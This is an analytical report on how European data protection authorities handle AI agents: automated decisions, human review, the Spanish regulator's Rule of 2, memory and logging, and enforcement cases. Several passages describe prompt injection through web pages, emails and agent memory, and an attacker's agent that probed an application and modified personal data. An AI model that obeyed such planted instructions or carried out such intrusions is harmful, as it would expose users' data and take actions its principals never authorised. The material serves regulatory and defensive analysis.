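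The Italian authority, the Garante, had ruled on platform work earlier. Its first order against Foodinho, a delivery company in the Glovo group, is dated 10 June 2021 (Garante, *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*). Foodinho's algorithms could exclude riders from work, and riders had no procedure for reaching a human, stating their case or contesting the result (GRC World Forums). The Garante fined the company €2.6 million.

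In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho another €5 million over the data of more than 35,000 riders. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) notes that the company was still sending standardised messages to riders whose accounts it blocked. Software still rated riders and allocated shifts, and riders still had no way to obtain human intervention, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. Foodinho did not contest the second order, paid a reduced fine and obtained 90 more days to change its systems, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. More than three years after the first order, which covered a single system at a single company, that system still did not comply with the law.

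### Six hundred refusals a day

The EU authorities' joint guidelines on automated decisions, as summarised by Metikoš, say that human involvement must be more than symbolic and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A decision is no longer solely automated if the reviewer also takes other factors into account, according to a passage of the guidelines quoted in lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University law blog. Reed and colleagues add that a reviewer needs to see what the system is doing and have the practical capacity to act, including enough time.

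Suppose an insurer's agent proposes refusing 600 claims a day, and one employee approves all the refusals in an eight-hour shift. She has 48 seconds for each, or 42 if she takes an hour for lunch.

Article 22 sets no minimum time for human review, and 48 seconds may be enough for some refusals. If the policy ended in March and the accident happened in May, the employee only has to compare two dates. But if the agent has concluded from a medical report and six photographs that a claimant is exaggerating a back injury, she cannot read the report in that time, so she would be approving the agent's summary of it. An insurer that allows 48 seconds for every refusal would probably not have meaningful human review in the harder cases, even if the employee is a qualified claims handler with full authority to say no.

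A data protection authority could also check how often the insurer's reviewer uses her power to reverse the agent's refusals. She handles 12,000 refusals in a month of twenty working days. If she has reversed none, either the agent is almost never wrong or she is not checking. The insurer could find out which by putting some deliberately wrong refusals in her queue.

Proper review would need more people. At ten minutes a case, 600 refusals take 100 hours, a day's work for thirteen employees. Sorting the cases first would reduce that number. If 400 refusals depend on a single date or document and take a minute each, and the other 200 take twelve minutes, six employees can do the work. Fixed rules should do the sorting, because an agent that picks which cases get a quick look has already influenced the outcome. Checking a random sample of 60 would be good quality control, but the other 540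 refusals would still go out without a human decision.

The insurer could instead admit that the agent decides alone and rely on the contract exception. If one claimant in twenty contests a refusal, the same employee would have 30 cases a day and 16 minutes for each. Her decisions may well be better than her 48-second approvals, but only people who contest would benefit. The insurer would also have to show that automation is necessary for the contract, which is harder when it could hire more staff. For health data, it would also need explicit consent or a suitable law.

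Having enough time to review a decision does not guarantee a real check. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that reviewers will eventually stop exercising judgment and "rubber-stamp" whatever the AI suggests. They cite research on overreliance, including a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck in which participants followed advice they knew came from an AI even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. François Biltgen, a judge at the CJEU, has spoken of the "blind trust" that opaque systems require of their users and of the people they affect (Biltgen 2024, in *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*).

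A laboratory experiment cannot show how often a trained claims handler would make the same mistake, but it suggests that an insurer should not rely on a reviewer's good intentions. The insurer could, for instance, ask her to record her own view of a difficult claim before seeing the agent's proposal.

### Which step is the decision?

An agent's refusal usually follows several steps. The insurer's agent might get a fraud score from an outside service, choose which documents to open, summarise them and propose a refusal. The employee then approves it and the agent sends the letter. The insurer would say that the employee's approval is the decision. After SCHUFA, an authority could argue that the fraud score is the decision if the employee nearly always refuses claims with a high score.

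A 2023 commentary published on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, notes that the SCHUFA ruling depended on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same would be true of agents, so the insurer's own records could show where the decision is made. Whether the scoring service's score counts as a decision depends on how much its customers rely on it, which the service may not know. If they rely on it heavily, the service is in KSV1870's position, with no contract with the claimant and probably no consent. When an agent chooses its own tools, the service may not even know that an insurer is using its score.

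SCHUFA applies less clearly if the insurer calculates the score itself, because the CJEU was worried about a gap between separate companies. Here one company holds all the information and is responsible for the whole chain. But an authority could reach a similar result through the Uber ruling, by asking whether the employee added anything to the score.

A company can truthfully say that a human decided whom to hire and still break the rule. For example, an agent reads 400 job applications and passes ten candidates to a manager, who interviews them and hires one. No human looks at the other 390 applications, so the agent alone makes the final decision to reject those candidates. That decision is serious because they lose the chance of a job.

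Not every step that influences the outcome is a decision. The CJEU's test was whether the score played a "determining role". An agent's summary usually does not play that role if the reviewer also opens the file, but it may if she sees only the summary. If the agent leaves out a surgeon's letter that supports the claim, she cannot know to ask for it. A company that wants its reviewers' work to count as human oversight should give them the original documents and a record of what the agent opened and what it ignored.

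### Actions that need no human

Most agent actions do not affect anyone enough to trigger Article 22. An agent can sort a mailbox, draft replies, move a meeting or book a restaurant table without a human reviewer.

It is still unclear how significant a decision's effects must be for Article 22 to apply. The Dun & Bradstreet case concerned a contract worth €10 a month, but the referring court's questions to the CJEU assumed that Article 22 applied. Austria's Supreme Court has since asked the CJEU about a smaller disadvantage, in a case where a consumer association sued the online shop Universal Versand for automatically refusing some customers options such as payment in instalments because of their credit scores (MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025)). If such a refusal is significant enough, many routine decisions by AI sales agents would need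 either a human reviewer or an exception.

Purchases are harder to classify. An agent that buys a flight commits its user to a contract, which is a legal effect in the ordinary sense. But the GDPR's preamble describes the decisions at issue as "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, and buying a flight doesn't evaluate anyone. The SCHUFA, Dun & Bradstreet, Uber and Foodinho cases all involved companies judging customers or workers.

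Many of the mistakes people fear from a personal agent are of this other kind, such as sending a private email to the wrong person, deleting ten years of photographs or booking a non-refundable hotel in the wrong city. None of these actions involves evaluating a person, so Article 22 probably does not require a human to approve them, however much harm they do. As with Marta's cancelled holiday, an authority would instead have to object to how the agent handled personal data.

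## What limits on agents' autonomy do the authorities ask for?

Several European data protection authorities have begun to go beyond Article 22 by setting out when an agent should stop and ask a person, which accounts it should be able to open and what data it should delete. Most of their texts on this appeared between November 2025 and October 2026, and they vary widely in length and ambition.

### Who has published what

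The EDPS covered agents in November 2025, in the latest edition of its technology forecasts. According to the EDPS's *TechSonar*, the series is meant to anticipate trends and inform debate within the EU institutions. The EDPS's summary of the year lists its work on agents under technological foresight, next to AI companions.

The UK's ICO followed in January 2026 with a report that looks two to five years ahead. The ICO says in the introduction that reports in this series are "not guidance or formal regulatory expectations". It is separately preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In its press release *AI'll get that* (2026), the ICO promised to monitor agents throughout the year and make clear to developers and users what the law requires.

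OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that had become popular very quickly, prompted the Dutch authority's warning of 12 February 2026. Users give OpenClaw full access to their computer, including email, files and online services, and it can then act without prior approval (Security Management, *AP waarschuwt voor grote beveiligingsrisico's bij AI-agents*). The authority warned of data breaches, account takeovers and unauthorised remote access (PPC Land, *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan horse for hackers*). It told users and companies to keep such tools off sensitive systems (MLex, *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns*, 2026).

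Six days later the Spanish authority, the AEPD, published the most detailed of these texts, the 71-page *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the AEPD as the first European authority to publish such detailed guidance on agents. The guide, which the AEPD calls an introductory study, leaves out agents that people use at home. The AEPD covered those in October in *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, which gives users ten pieces of advice. Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026), a Spanish news agency's report of 27 October, led with the advice not to give agents permanent permission to act. Ireland's statement followed on 4 December.

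### What an agent changes

The AEPD begins by playing down the novelty of agents. Its example is an agent that notices a trip in an employee's diary, compares hotels and trains, buys the tickets and sends the employee the itinerary. An office assistant or an outside travel agency used to do the same job with the same data. To avoid the "technological fog" that can descend as soon as somebody mentions agents, the AEPD wants the company to analyse the job first as if people were doing it, and only then ask what the agent changes.

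A language model may now plan the work, and the AEPD worries about errors that build on each other. An agent might word a database query badly, get back half the records, treat them as complete and act on the result. The risk grows with the length of the task. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and never catches its own mistakes will complete a thirty-step task without error only about 55% of the time. The same request can also produce a different plan on another day, so a successful test before launch is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software. The AEPD suggests that companies fix the main stages themselves and let the model work out the details, as a law firm might do with the stages of a court case.

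Agents with access to tools also send information out of the organisation every time they call an outside service. The user and the company may not notice, because the call is not the final result. For example, an agent checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list could download the whole list or ask the organiser about one name. The AEPD points out that a human assistant faces the same choice, and that in both cases the outcome depends on the instructions given.

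An agent that holds a user's login can accept terms of service, consent to tracking or sign a contract in the user's name. The AEPD proposes giving agents one-time tokens in place of the user's identity, partly so that the agents cannot give effective consent.

### What can go wrong

The AEPD divides the threats into those from authorised processing and those from unauthorised processing. An agent working as the company allowed can still open too many files, drift from its purpose, or build detailed profiles of the employees who use it. It can also store its own output and later treat it as fact, which reinforces any bias in that output. When something fails, the company may blame the employee supervising the agent for a design fault.

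Most of the unauthorised threats are forms of prompt injection. The malicious instruction may be in a web page or a document as well as an email. It may also stay in the agent's memory until a later task triggers it, when the agent no longer has a record of its source. An agent with logins to several services can spread an attack from one to another. Attackers can also piece together confidential information from many answers that look harmless individually.

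In its advice to users, the AEPD concedes that no measure completely removes the risk of somebody deceiving an agent. The best protection is therefore to limit what a deceived agent can do. This is why OpenClaw's combination of full access and independent action is dangerous even when the user's instructions are sensible.

### The Rule of 2

The most concrete limit in the Spanish guide comes from computer security. The developers of Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome browser, set out a "rule of 2" for running software safely in 2021, and Meta, among others, has since adapted it to agents. In the AEPD's version, the rule concerns three properties:

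1. The agent processes uncontrolled information, such as email from anyone, which may contain an attack.
2. The agent can reach sensitive information.
3. The agent can act automatically.

A company should not allow an agent to use untrusted information, have access to sensitive information or personal data, and act automatically all at once. It may be able to manage an agent that does two of these. An agent that uses untrusted information and has access to sensitive or personal data must not take any automatic action, inside or outside the organisation, without human supervision. An agent that has such access and acts automatically may run only if the company can guarantee the integrity and security of the information it uses. An agent that uses untrusted information and acts automatically must have no access to sensitive information or personal data.

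The guide's example is an agent that replies to email automatically. The travel company's customer service agent from the earlier example has all three properties, because any stranger can write to it, it can look up bookings that mention hip operations, and it can pay refunds. The company therefore has to remove one of them.

It could remove automatic action. The agent would read Marta's email, find her booking and prepare the new flights and the refund for an employee to approve. Requiring approval only for payments and outgoing messages would not be enough, because the condition also covers effects inside the organisation. The AEPD's examples of automatic action include changing the agent's long-term memory and copying sensitive information to another internal store, so an agent that needs approval for every refund but can change its memory without approval still has all three properties.

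The company could instead restrict the agent's input. Customers would log in and choose a booking, a new date and a reason from fixed fields, so the agent would never see free text. A login alone would not be enough, since the AEPD notes that legitimate users may also attack an agent. The fixed fields would work for routine changes, but Marta could not mention the wheelchair unless the form had a field for it.

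Or it could remove the sensitive data. An agent that knows only the timetable and the baggage rules could answer anyone automatically. Taken literally, a rule against accessing any personal data would stop the agent from reading email, because almost every email contains somebody's name. The AEPD presumably means data beyond the message itself, but its wording leaves this unclear.

The AEPD treats the rule as a minimum for security and a starting point for analysis. An agent that follows the rule can still rely on outdated records, collect more than it needs or make an unlawful decision about a child.

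In its October advice, the AEPD tells users to avoid tasks such as "summarise my new emails and reply to all of them", or else to make the agent ask before any external action. This is simpler than the rule for organisations, and looser, because it lets the agent change its own memory without asking.

### When a person has to approve

The AEPD's scheme has four levels of autonomy: the agent proposes and a human acts, the agent and a human work together, the agent acts after consulting a human or getting approval, or the agent acts while a human watches. The company should choose a level for each use, based on evidence, and document its reasons. An agent can do low-risk work by itself, while high-risk work needs human intervention at many points.

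The AEPD lists four kinds of action that may need approval. High-impact actions include editing sensitive data and taking final decisions in fields such as health and law. Irreversible actions include permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Unusual actions include choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The fourth kind is actions that exceed limits set by the user, such as a maximum price for purchases.

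The limits the authorities ask for go well beyond Article 22. The AEPD bases them on the company's general duty to manage risk, and gives the example of an agent that endangers confidentiality by sending an email or a file. This part of the guidance would cover deleted photographs and misdirected letters, at least when a company runs the agent.

Applied literally, however, the second category would require a person to approve every email an agent sends. The guide says only that the checkpoints "may include" these actions, so a company has some discretion. It could also reduce approvals by making more actions reversible, which the AEPD also recommends considering. If "delete" moves a file to a folder for thirty days, and an email waits ten minutes before it is sent, a person can correct many mistakes afterwards, though payments are harder to reverse.

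The AEPD also says a human supervisor needs authority, competence, enough time, independence from pressure, and the ability to look at information the system did not use. It says companies should regularly audit whether supervision works, and consider a second reviewer for automated processes that greatly affect people's rights.

People who are asked for approval too often may stop checking what they approve. The AEPD tells users to read the recipient, amount, date and attachment before approving something, because a summary can hide the essentials, and not to press "approve all" just to stop the questions. It also warns them against "always allow" settings unless these are necessary. This advice is sensible, but somebody whose agent asks forty times a day will be tempted to use both options. The guide for organisations recognises automation bias as a threat but sets no limit on how many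 approvals one person can handle.

The ICO is more descriptive, noting that many current agents already let whoever deploys them set a spending limit, above which the agent must ask for approval. It doubts that such controls will always be enough, because the more open-ended a task is, the harder it is to specify in advance what the user wants.

### What the agent may remember

The Spanish guide discusses memory at more length than any other part of an agent's design. The AEPD separates working memory, which the agent uses to do its job, from the logs that record what it did. Working memory can last for one task or for years, and it may hold facts about the user, past events, or rules the agent has worked out.

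A company's options range from putting everything into a single store and letting the agent decide what is relevant to dividing the agent's memory by purpose, case and user. With a single store, another customer could trick the agent into revealing something about Marta's mother's operation, and the marketing department could come across it while using the same agent for a campaign. The AEPD leaves the degree of separation to the company, but treats a lack of separation between different purposes as a threat.

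The AEPD also recommends strict deletion periods for each category of data, automatic expiry of unused entries, and removal of any passwords the agent has stored. It says companies should be able to switch memory off for risky steps. It advises users to use the service's own memory controls rather than rely on telling the agent to forget something, and notes that deleting a chat, deleting a memory and deleting a connected app have different effects.

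The ICO is more concerned about false memories. An invented or outdated fact can affect many later decisions, and correcting it may require anything from resetting preferences to changing the model. The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose agent judges a tenant's reliability from incorrect information. If the agent collected that information from many sources and drew its own conclusions, the tenant and the company may both be unable to find the original mistake.

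### What the logs should contain

The AEPD recommends recording the data used at each step, the sources and services the agent consulted, and the inputs and outputs. To make a decision repeatable, the company should also keep the model's randomness settings.

But a log this complete is itself a large collection of personal data, and it can be used to monitor employees. Logs are a particular problem when several of a company's agents share a language model, because the model's logs may combine information from customer service, recruitment and accounts. The AEPD suggests that the shared model's logs record only where each request came from and what type it was. The company would store the full content separately for each purpose, with separate rules and deletion periods.

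Companies also have to read the logs. The ICO expects that they may need a separate system or agent to monitor the logs and intervene, and is unsure whether companies will be able to keep up as the number of agents grows. The AEPD is firmer, saying that the more a company automates its processing, the more it must automate the checks.

### How the texts compare

The table below omits the Dutch warning because its main advice is to keep a type of agent away from sensitive systems altogether. It also omits the EDPS forecast because that is part of a series meant to anticipate trends.

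| Question | ICO report | AEPD guide for organisations | AEPD advice to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The organisations that develop, deploy or integrate the agent; suppliers should also have good governance in place before they sell it | The controller, who cannot shift the duty to the employee supervising the agent | Users may be responsible for actions they have allowed |
| Which actions need approval? | Examples only, such as purchases above a set amount or access to certain personal data | High-impact, irreversible and unusual actions, plus any the user adds | Sending, publishing, sharing, deleting, paying, signing contracts and accepting terms |
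| How should access be limited? | To what the stated purpose requires | A list of approved services for each use, with minimal and expiring permissions | Read-only access where possible, to one folder or calendar instead of the whole account |
| How long may memory last? | The ordinary limits on storage apply | A strict period for each category of data, but no figures | Users should review and delete it, and use temporary chats for delicate matters |
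| What should the record show? | The agent's decisions, in a form people can read and verify | Data, sources, services, inputs and outputs at each step | What the agent opened, when, and what it changed |

The authorities agree most closely on limiting agents' access to information. The ICO rejects giving an agent information just because it might be useful one day, and the AEPD applies the "need to know" principle. The ICO reports that some people it consulted wanted to widen access gradually as an agent proved reliable, while others thought agents needed broad context from the start to work well.

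The ICO emphasises suppliers' responsibility, while the AEPD reminds users that they may have to answer for what they allowed an agent to do. Both can be right, because a user with no duties under the GDPR may still owe money under a contract the agent made on their behalf.

### Could an engineer tell whether an agent complies?

An engineer at the travel company could check some of the Spanish recommendations in an afternoon. She could look for any route through the system that gives the agent all three properties in the Rule of 2. She could also check whether the system has a list of approved services, whether permissions expire, whether the agent stops after a fixed number of steps, and whether someone can reverse a booking change.

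The AEPD sets no threshold for some of its other recommendations. It does not say how many steps are too many, how many days an agent may remember a seat preference, or how large a refund must be to count as high-impact. This is understandable, since a bank and a bicycle shop need different limits. But two competent engineers could follow the guide and build very different agents, and neither could be sure that an inspector would approve.

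Completing every item would not prove compliance either. Even with perfect logs and approvals, an agent is illegal if the company has no legal ground for reading the emails. The AEPD states that its guide does not assess any particular use of an agent, and it warns against adding measures without evidence that they work, which it calls "security theatre".

Much of the guidance restates the GDPR, which already covers the controller's responsibility, data minimisation, people's rights over their data and safeguards for automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* describes the guide as useful mainly because it maps these duties onto the way agents work. The guide adds the Rule of 2, separation of memory, and approval before irreversible actions. The GDPR mentions none of these, but it does require "appropriate"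 measures. Companies don't have to follow the guide itself, though an authority can cite it when asking a company why its measures were appropriate.

Advisers can make such texts sound firmer than they are. *The autonomous governance frontier*, an analysis of the ICO report by the British law firm Freeths, says that the ICO "mandates" substantive human oversight. It sets out four levels of risk, with human approval for financial transactions above set thresholds and mandatory human review when an agent rejects a job applicant. But the ICO had expressly denied that its report contained formal expectations, and had mentioned spending limits as something many agents already offer. Freeths also says that agents almost always require an impact assessment, while the AEPD says that this depends on the use. A client who follows Freeths' advice will probably build a more cautious agent than the ICO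 has asked for.

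## What have the authorities made AI companies do?

Companies are free to disagree with the authorities' guidance on agents, so an authority that wants a product changed has to use its powers or convince the company that it would. Since 2023, European authorities have ordered AI companies to stop using people's data, fined them, and taken one to court. Ireland's authority has also discussed many products with their makers before Europeans could use them. Most of these cases concern chatbots or the training of the models behind them, and the few that involve agents are recent.

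### Italy's block on ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without meeting the GDPR's requirements, which led several data protection authorities to act, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*. The Italian authority, the Garante, went furthest, ordering OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order was provisional, so the Garante could issue it before finishing its investigation.

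On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a software bug had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and had exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no apparent legal ground for training its models on that data. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

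OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy the next day. On 11 April the Garante listed what the company had to do to restore it, mostly by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how ChatGPT used personal data and give everyone, including people who had never used it, a way to object to their data being used for training. It also had to ask users their age, and let people have false statements about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks, with fuller notices, new forms and an age question.

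The block clearly caused some of these changes, because OpenAI made the objection form for Europeans and the age question for Italians. It is harder to tell whether the block led OpenAI to let users everywhere switch off their chat history from 25 April, which also kept those conversations out of training. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Reuters that this came from months of earlier work and not from the Italian block. A company has reasons to say so, but the timing alone doesn't prove her wrong. OpenAI did not have to retrain its model or change how ChatGPT answered questions.

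The Garante could act alone because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, and so no lead authority. OpenAI has since opened an establishment in Dublin. Today the Garante would normally have to leave such a case to the Irish authority, or use an urgency procedure that allows national measures for up to three months.

### Replika's age checks

Luka, a company in San Francisco, makes Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. The Garante ordered Luka to stop using Italians' data in February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order. The regulator was worried about children and emotionally fragile people, and the app had no age check. In June 2023 the Garante suspended the order on condition that Luka introduced safeguards.

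In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka, Replika's developer, €5 million. It found that Luka had lacked a valid legal ground for processing personal data at the time of the block, and that the age check Luka added because of the block was still deficient. The delivery company Foodinho was similarly slow to give its riders access to a human after the Garante's first order. The Garante gave up its best means of pressure on Luka when it let Replika back, and then took another 22 months to reach a final decision.

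### What happened to the fines

The Garante ended its investigation of OpenAI in December 2024, almost 21 months after the block, with a fine of €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal ground, had told users too little, and had failed to notify it of the data breach. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet telling people how to object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was almost twenty times the company's Italian revenue in the period concerned.

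The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 while it considered OpenAI's appeal, and reportedly annulled the fine a year later. The objection form and the age question did not depend on that case because OpenAI had introduced them at the time of the block.

Irish fines are much larger, but companies have paid very little of them so far. By September 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm an Irish fine before it becomes payable.

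TikTok's case does not concern AI, but it shows how long a contested decision can take. The DPC opened an inquiry in 2021 into TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China, and in 2025 it fined the company €530 million and ordered changes. TikTok appealed. According to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), the High Court in June 2026 upheld both the finding that TikTok had broken the law and the DPC's right to fine it, but left the amount for a later judgment. The court also proposed sending the question of corrective orders back to the DPC. These orders determine what a company must do differently, and they were still unsettled nearly five years after the inquiry began, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that fines will change AI agents.

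A company can keep selling its product while it contests a fine for years, but it starts losing customers on the first day its product is blocked.

### Ireland takes X to court

The DPC has also used the courts to get a quick result. In 2024 the social network X was training its chatbot Grok on European users' public posts. That August the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an order against X. *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024*, a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, calls this step unprecedented. X agreed within days to suspend its use of the data. *Irish DPC Report Shows Continued AI Scrutiny*, an article on the compliance news site GRC Report, credits the court proceedings for the suspension. In September X made its promise permanent and the DPC ended the case.

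X gave its promise to a court, so breaking it would have been more serious than breaking a promise to a regulator. But the promise covered only posts that X collected between 7 May and 1 August 2024. The judge never had to decide whether training on the posts was legal.

The DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in the second quarter of 2025. According to McCann FitzGerald, it is examining whether the training was lawful, whether X used the posts for a purpose compatible with the one it collected them for, and whether it told users enough. The inquiry was not among those the DPC concluded in 2025, according to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The DPC had needed only days to stop X from using one batch of posts, but by the end of 2025, more than a year later, it had not ruled on whether X could use such posts at all.

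### Reviews before launch

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) does most of its work on AI without a court case or a formal decision. Companies tell the DPC about a planned product, or the DPC asks about one, and its staff read the risk assessments and recommend changes. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes this as a voluntary model, separate from formal inquiries, that lets the DPC influence a product's design before any processing starts. It calls the arrangement a "quasi-regulatory sandbox"; a regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which companies develop products under a regulator's supervision.

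The DPC reviewed about 180 AI products and services in this way between 2021 and 2025. They included language models, age checks, facial recognition and agents, from companies such as Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and DeepSeek (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The DPC reported a significant increase over the period, which it attributed partly to generative AI.

Cathal Ryan, a deputy commissioner at Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), said in May 2026 that AI accounted for 25% of the DPC's engagement with companies and other controllers, according to Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. Generative AI made up 79% of that, or about a fifth of the total. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, a law firm's summary, lists 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025, of which 498 were with multinational technology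 companies. Of these, the DPC started 57% and the companies 43%. The DPC also concluded four large-scale inquiries that year.

Most of the AI reviews ended in recommendations, most often about what companies tell people. Transparency problems came up in 72% of the supervision unit's decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate, for example because fraudsters might evade a detection system once they knew about it. The DPC replied that companies must still explain things beforehand, even if they explain them afterwards. It also reported improvements in companies' legal grounds, how much data they used and the protection of children.

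The high figure for transparency is a mixed result. Better notices matter because people cannot object to a use of their data they don't know about, but a company can rewrite a notice without changing its product. If most recommendations led only to clearer wording, the 180 reviews would be weak evidence that the DPC shapes how AI products work.

In March 2025 LinkedIn told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it intended to train generative AI models on its European members' data from early November. According to the DPC's annual report, LinkedIn changed its plans after the DPC raised concerns. It cut both the kinds of data it would use and the period they would come from, improved its notices, and improved the measures that kept under-18s' data out of training. It also added filters for pages and groups where people might share sensitive information, such as trade union content. LinkedIn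 also had to produce more detailed risk assessments and report on how well its safeguards were working within five months of starting the training, according to the *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*.

The DPC has also led Meta to change how it controls outside access to data, which is closer to the problem of agents and their tools. In 2024 it sent Meta recommendations about outside developers who can obtain users' data through apps they build on its platforms. Meta extended its identity checks to all developers and introduced a compulsory questionnaire on how they handle data. Developers who do not complete the annual review now lose access to personal data until they do. A similar rule for the services an agent connects to would change what the agent could reach.

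### The review of ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI told the DPC in February 2025 that it planned to launch ChatGPT Agent in the EU. The agent can compare flight prices or book a restaurant table for a user, and keep working in a private account once the user has logged in. The DPC read OpenAI's impact assessment and asked for a technical demonstration of the agent's back end to see the safeguards the company had described.

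The DPC then asked OpenAI to inform users better. OpenAI revised the safety and privacy section of its help pages and linked to it from the screens that introduce the agent. It also added a warning there that users should monitor the agent because they were giving it significant authority to act for them. The agent became available in the EU in July 2025.

OpenAI had already trained the agent to ask for confirmation before significant actions such as completing a booking. The DPC examined this safeguard but did not report asking for more approvals, narrower access or a shorter memory. The warning was the change that came closest to human oversight, and it left the user to oversee the agent.

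The Spanish authority, the AEPD, would probably have asked for more. The agent read web pages that anyone could have written, could enter private accounts, and acted on its own between confirmations. The AEPD's Rule of 2, published seven months later, rules out that combination without human supervision. The Irish review could have settled whether a user glancing at the screen counts as supervision.

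The DPC's review doesn't seem to have delayed the launch much. OpenAI left the European Economic Area and Switzerland out of the agent's release on 17 July, but the DPC says the EU launch came the same month, so EU users waited two weeks at most. The DPC has no authority over Switzerland, which suggests that its review was not the only reason for the delay.

### Training on private messages

In a statement of 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) said it had talked to a number of global technology companies in the preceding weeks about agents and other personalised tools. It said several of them had planned to use an agent or a similar tool to take data from users' private messages and train their models on it. According to the DPC, all of those that had planned this have now committed not to do it.

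Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) considers training on private communications a serious intrusion on users and the people who write to them, and says the practice does not comply with the GDPR. It has obtained commitments from several companies not to train on special category data, such as health records, although talks on this continue. It had told the companies they could train on such data only if they fully complied with the GDPR, as the law already required.

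Several companies planned to train on the messages but dropped the plan after the DPC objected. Customers' anger might have stopped them later, but there is no sign of it here, since most customers did not know about the plan. The commitments also protect people who could not have protected themselves. The DPC reminds users that they can opt out of training, but the friend with coeliac disease cannot do so because she has never heard of it.

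The commitments concern training, however, and do not limit how far an agent may act alone. An agent can still read a user's entire mailbox, store what it finds, and send replies or make payments without asking. The DPC says that its statement deals only with the use of personal data to train models, and that it will continue to assess other issues with agents.

The DPC also does not name the companies, so outsiders cannot tell which agents the commitments cover. Nor has it published the commitments' wording, which leaves several practical questions unanswered. For example, if an agent summarises a private conversation and stores the summary, a company could argue that the summary is not a private message. The DPC's reasoning seems to cover the summary too, but users cannot check whether the companies agreed to that.

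### Spain's first notified breach with an agent

On 14 September 2026, Francisco Pérez Bes of the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, announced the first personal data breach involving an AI agent to be reported to the authority. According to his account, reported in *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026), an attacker outside the organisation used an agent running on a well-known language model. The agent searched generic files for vulnerabilities, logged in, and then looked for flaws in the application on its own. It found one that let it modify personal data and open invoices.

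The AEPD did not name the organisation or the model. Its information came from the organisation's notification, which the agency had not yet analysed. Pérez Bes added that the attacker's use of the model did not mean anyone had compromised the model or its provider's systems, and that one notification does not show a trend.

We can learn little from the case about whether authorities can regulate agents that companies offer to the public. The AEPD's powers apply most directly to the organisation that was attacked, which had a duty to keep the data secure. Pérez Bes therefore advised organisations that hold personal data to include AI attacks explicitly in their risk analyses, pay more attention to logins, and check whether procedures designed for human attackers are fast enough. A company with its own agent might also conclude that another agent may be testing its defences.

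### Has any company paid for an agent's mistakes?

Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok, a government department and two public education bodies a total of €530.8 million in 2025, but none of the fines was over an AI agent. In December 2026 it still said it would take further regulatory action where necessary against the companies that had planned to train on private messages.

The Italian fines against OpenAI and Luka were for chatbots. The Dutch fine of €825 million against Uber is a closer precedent for agents because Uber's software flagged and deactivated drivers' accounts, although it followed fixed procedures and did not plan its own work. An authority could use the same reasoning against a company whose agent dismissed workers without adequately informing them, but that reasoning would not help much against a personal agent that paid the wrong person.

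### Which instrument works fastest?

The table compares the main cases. TikTok is there only to show what can happen when a company fights a decision.

| Measure | Time until it took effect | Change to the product | Fate on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block on ChatGPT, 2023 | One day | Offline for four weeks, then an objection form, an age question and fuller notices | The Garante lifted it once OpenAI met the conditions |
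| Italy's block on Replika, 2023 | Immediate | An age check, still deficient in 2025 | The Garante suspended it after four months, on conditions |
| Italy's fine on OpenAI, 2024 | Almost 21 months after the block | None, though the Garante also ordered an information campaign | Suspended in 2025, reportedly annulled in 2026 |
| Ireland's court application against X, 2024 | Days | X stopped using one batch of posts to train Grok | No judgment, because X gave a permanent undertaking |
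| Ireland's fine and orders against TikTok, 2025 | Still unsettled in June 2026 | Depends on the orders | Findings upheld, amount and orders still open |
| Ireland's review of LinkedIn's AI training, 2025 | About eight months, before training began | Less data, more filters, better exclusion of under-18s | No decision to appeal |
| Ireland's review of ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | About five months, before launch | Notices and warnings | No decision to appeal |
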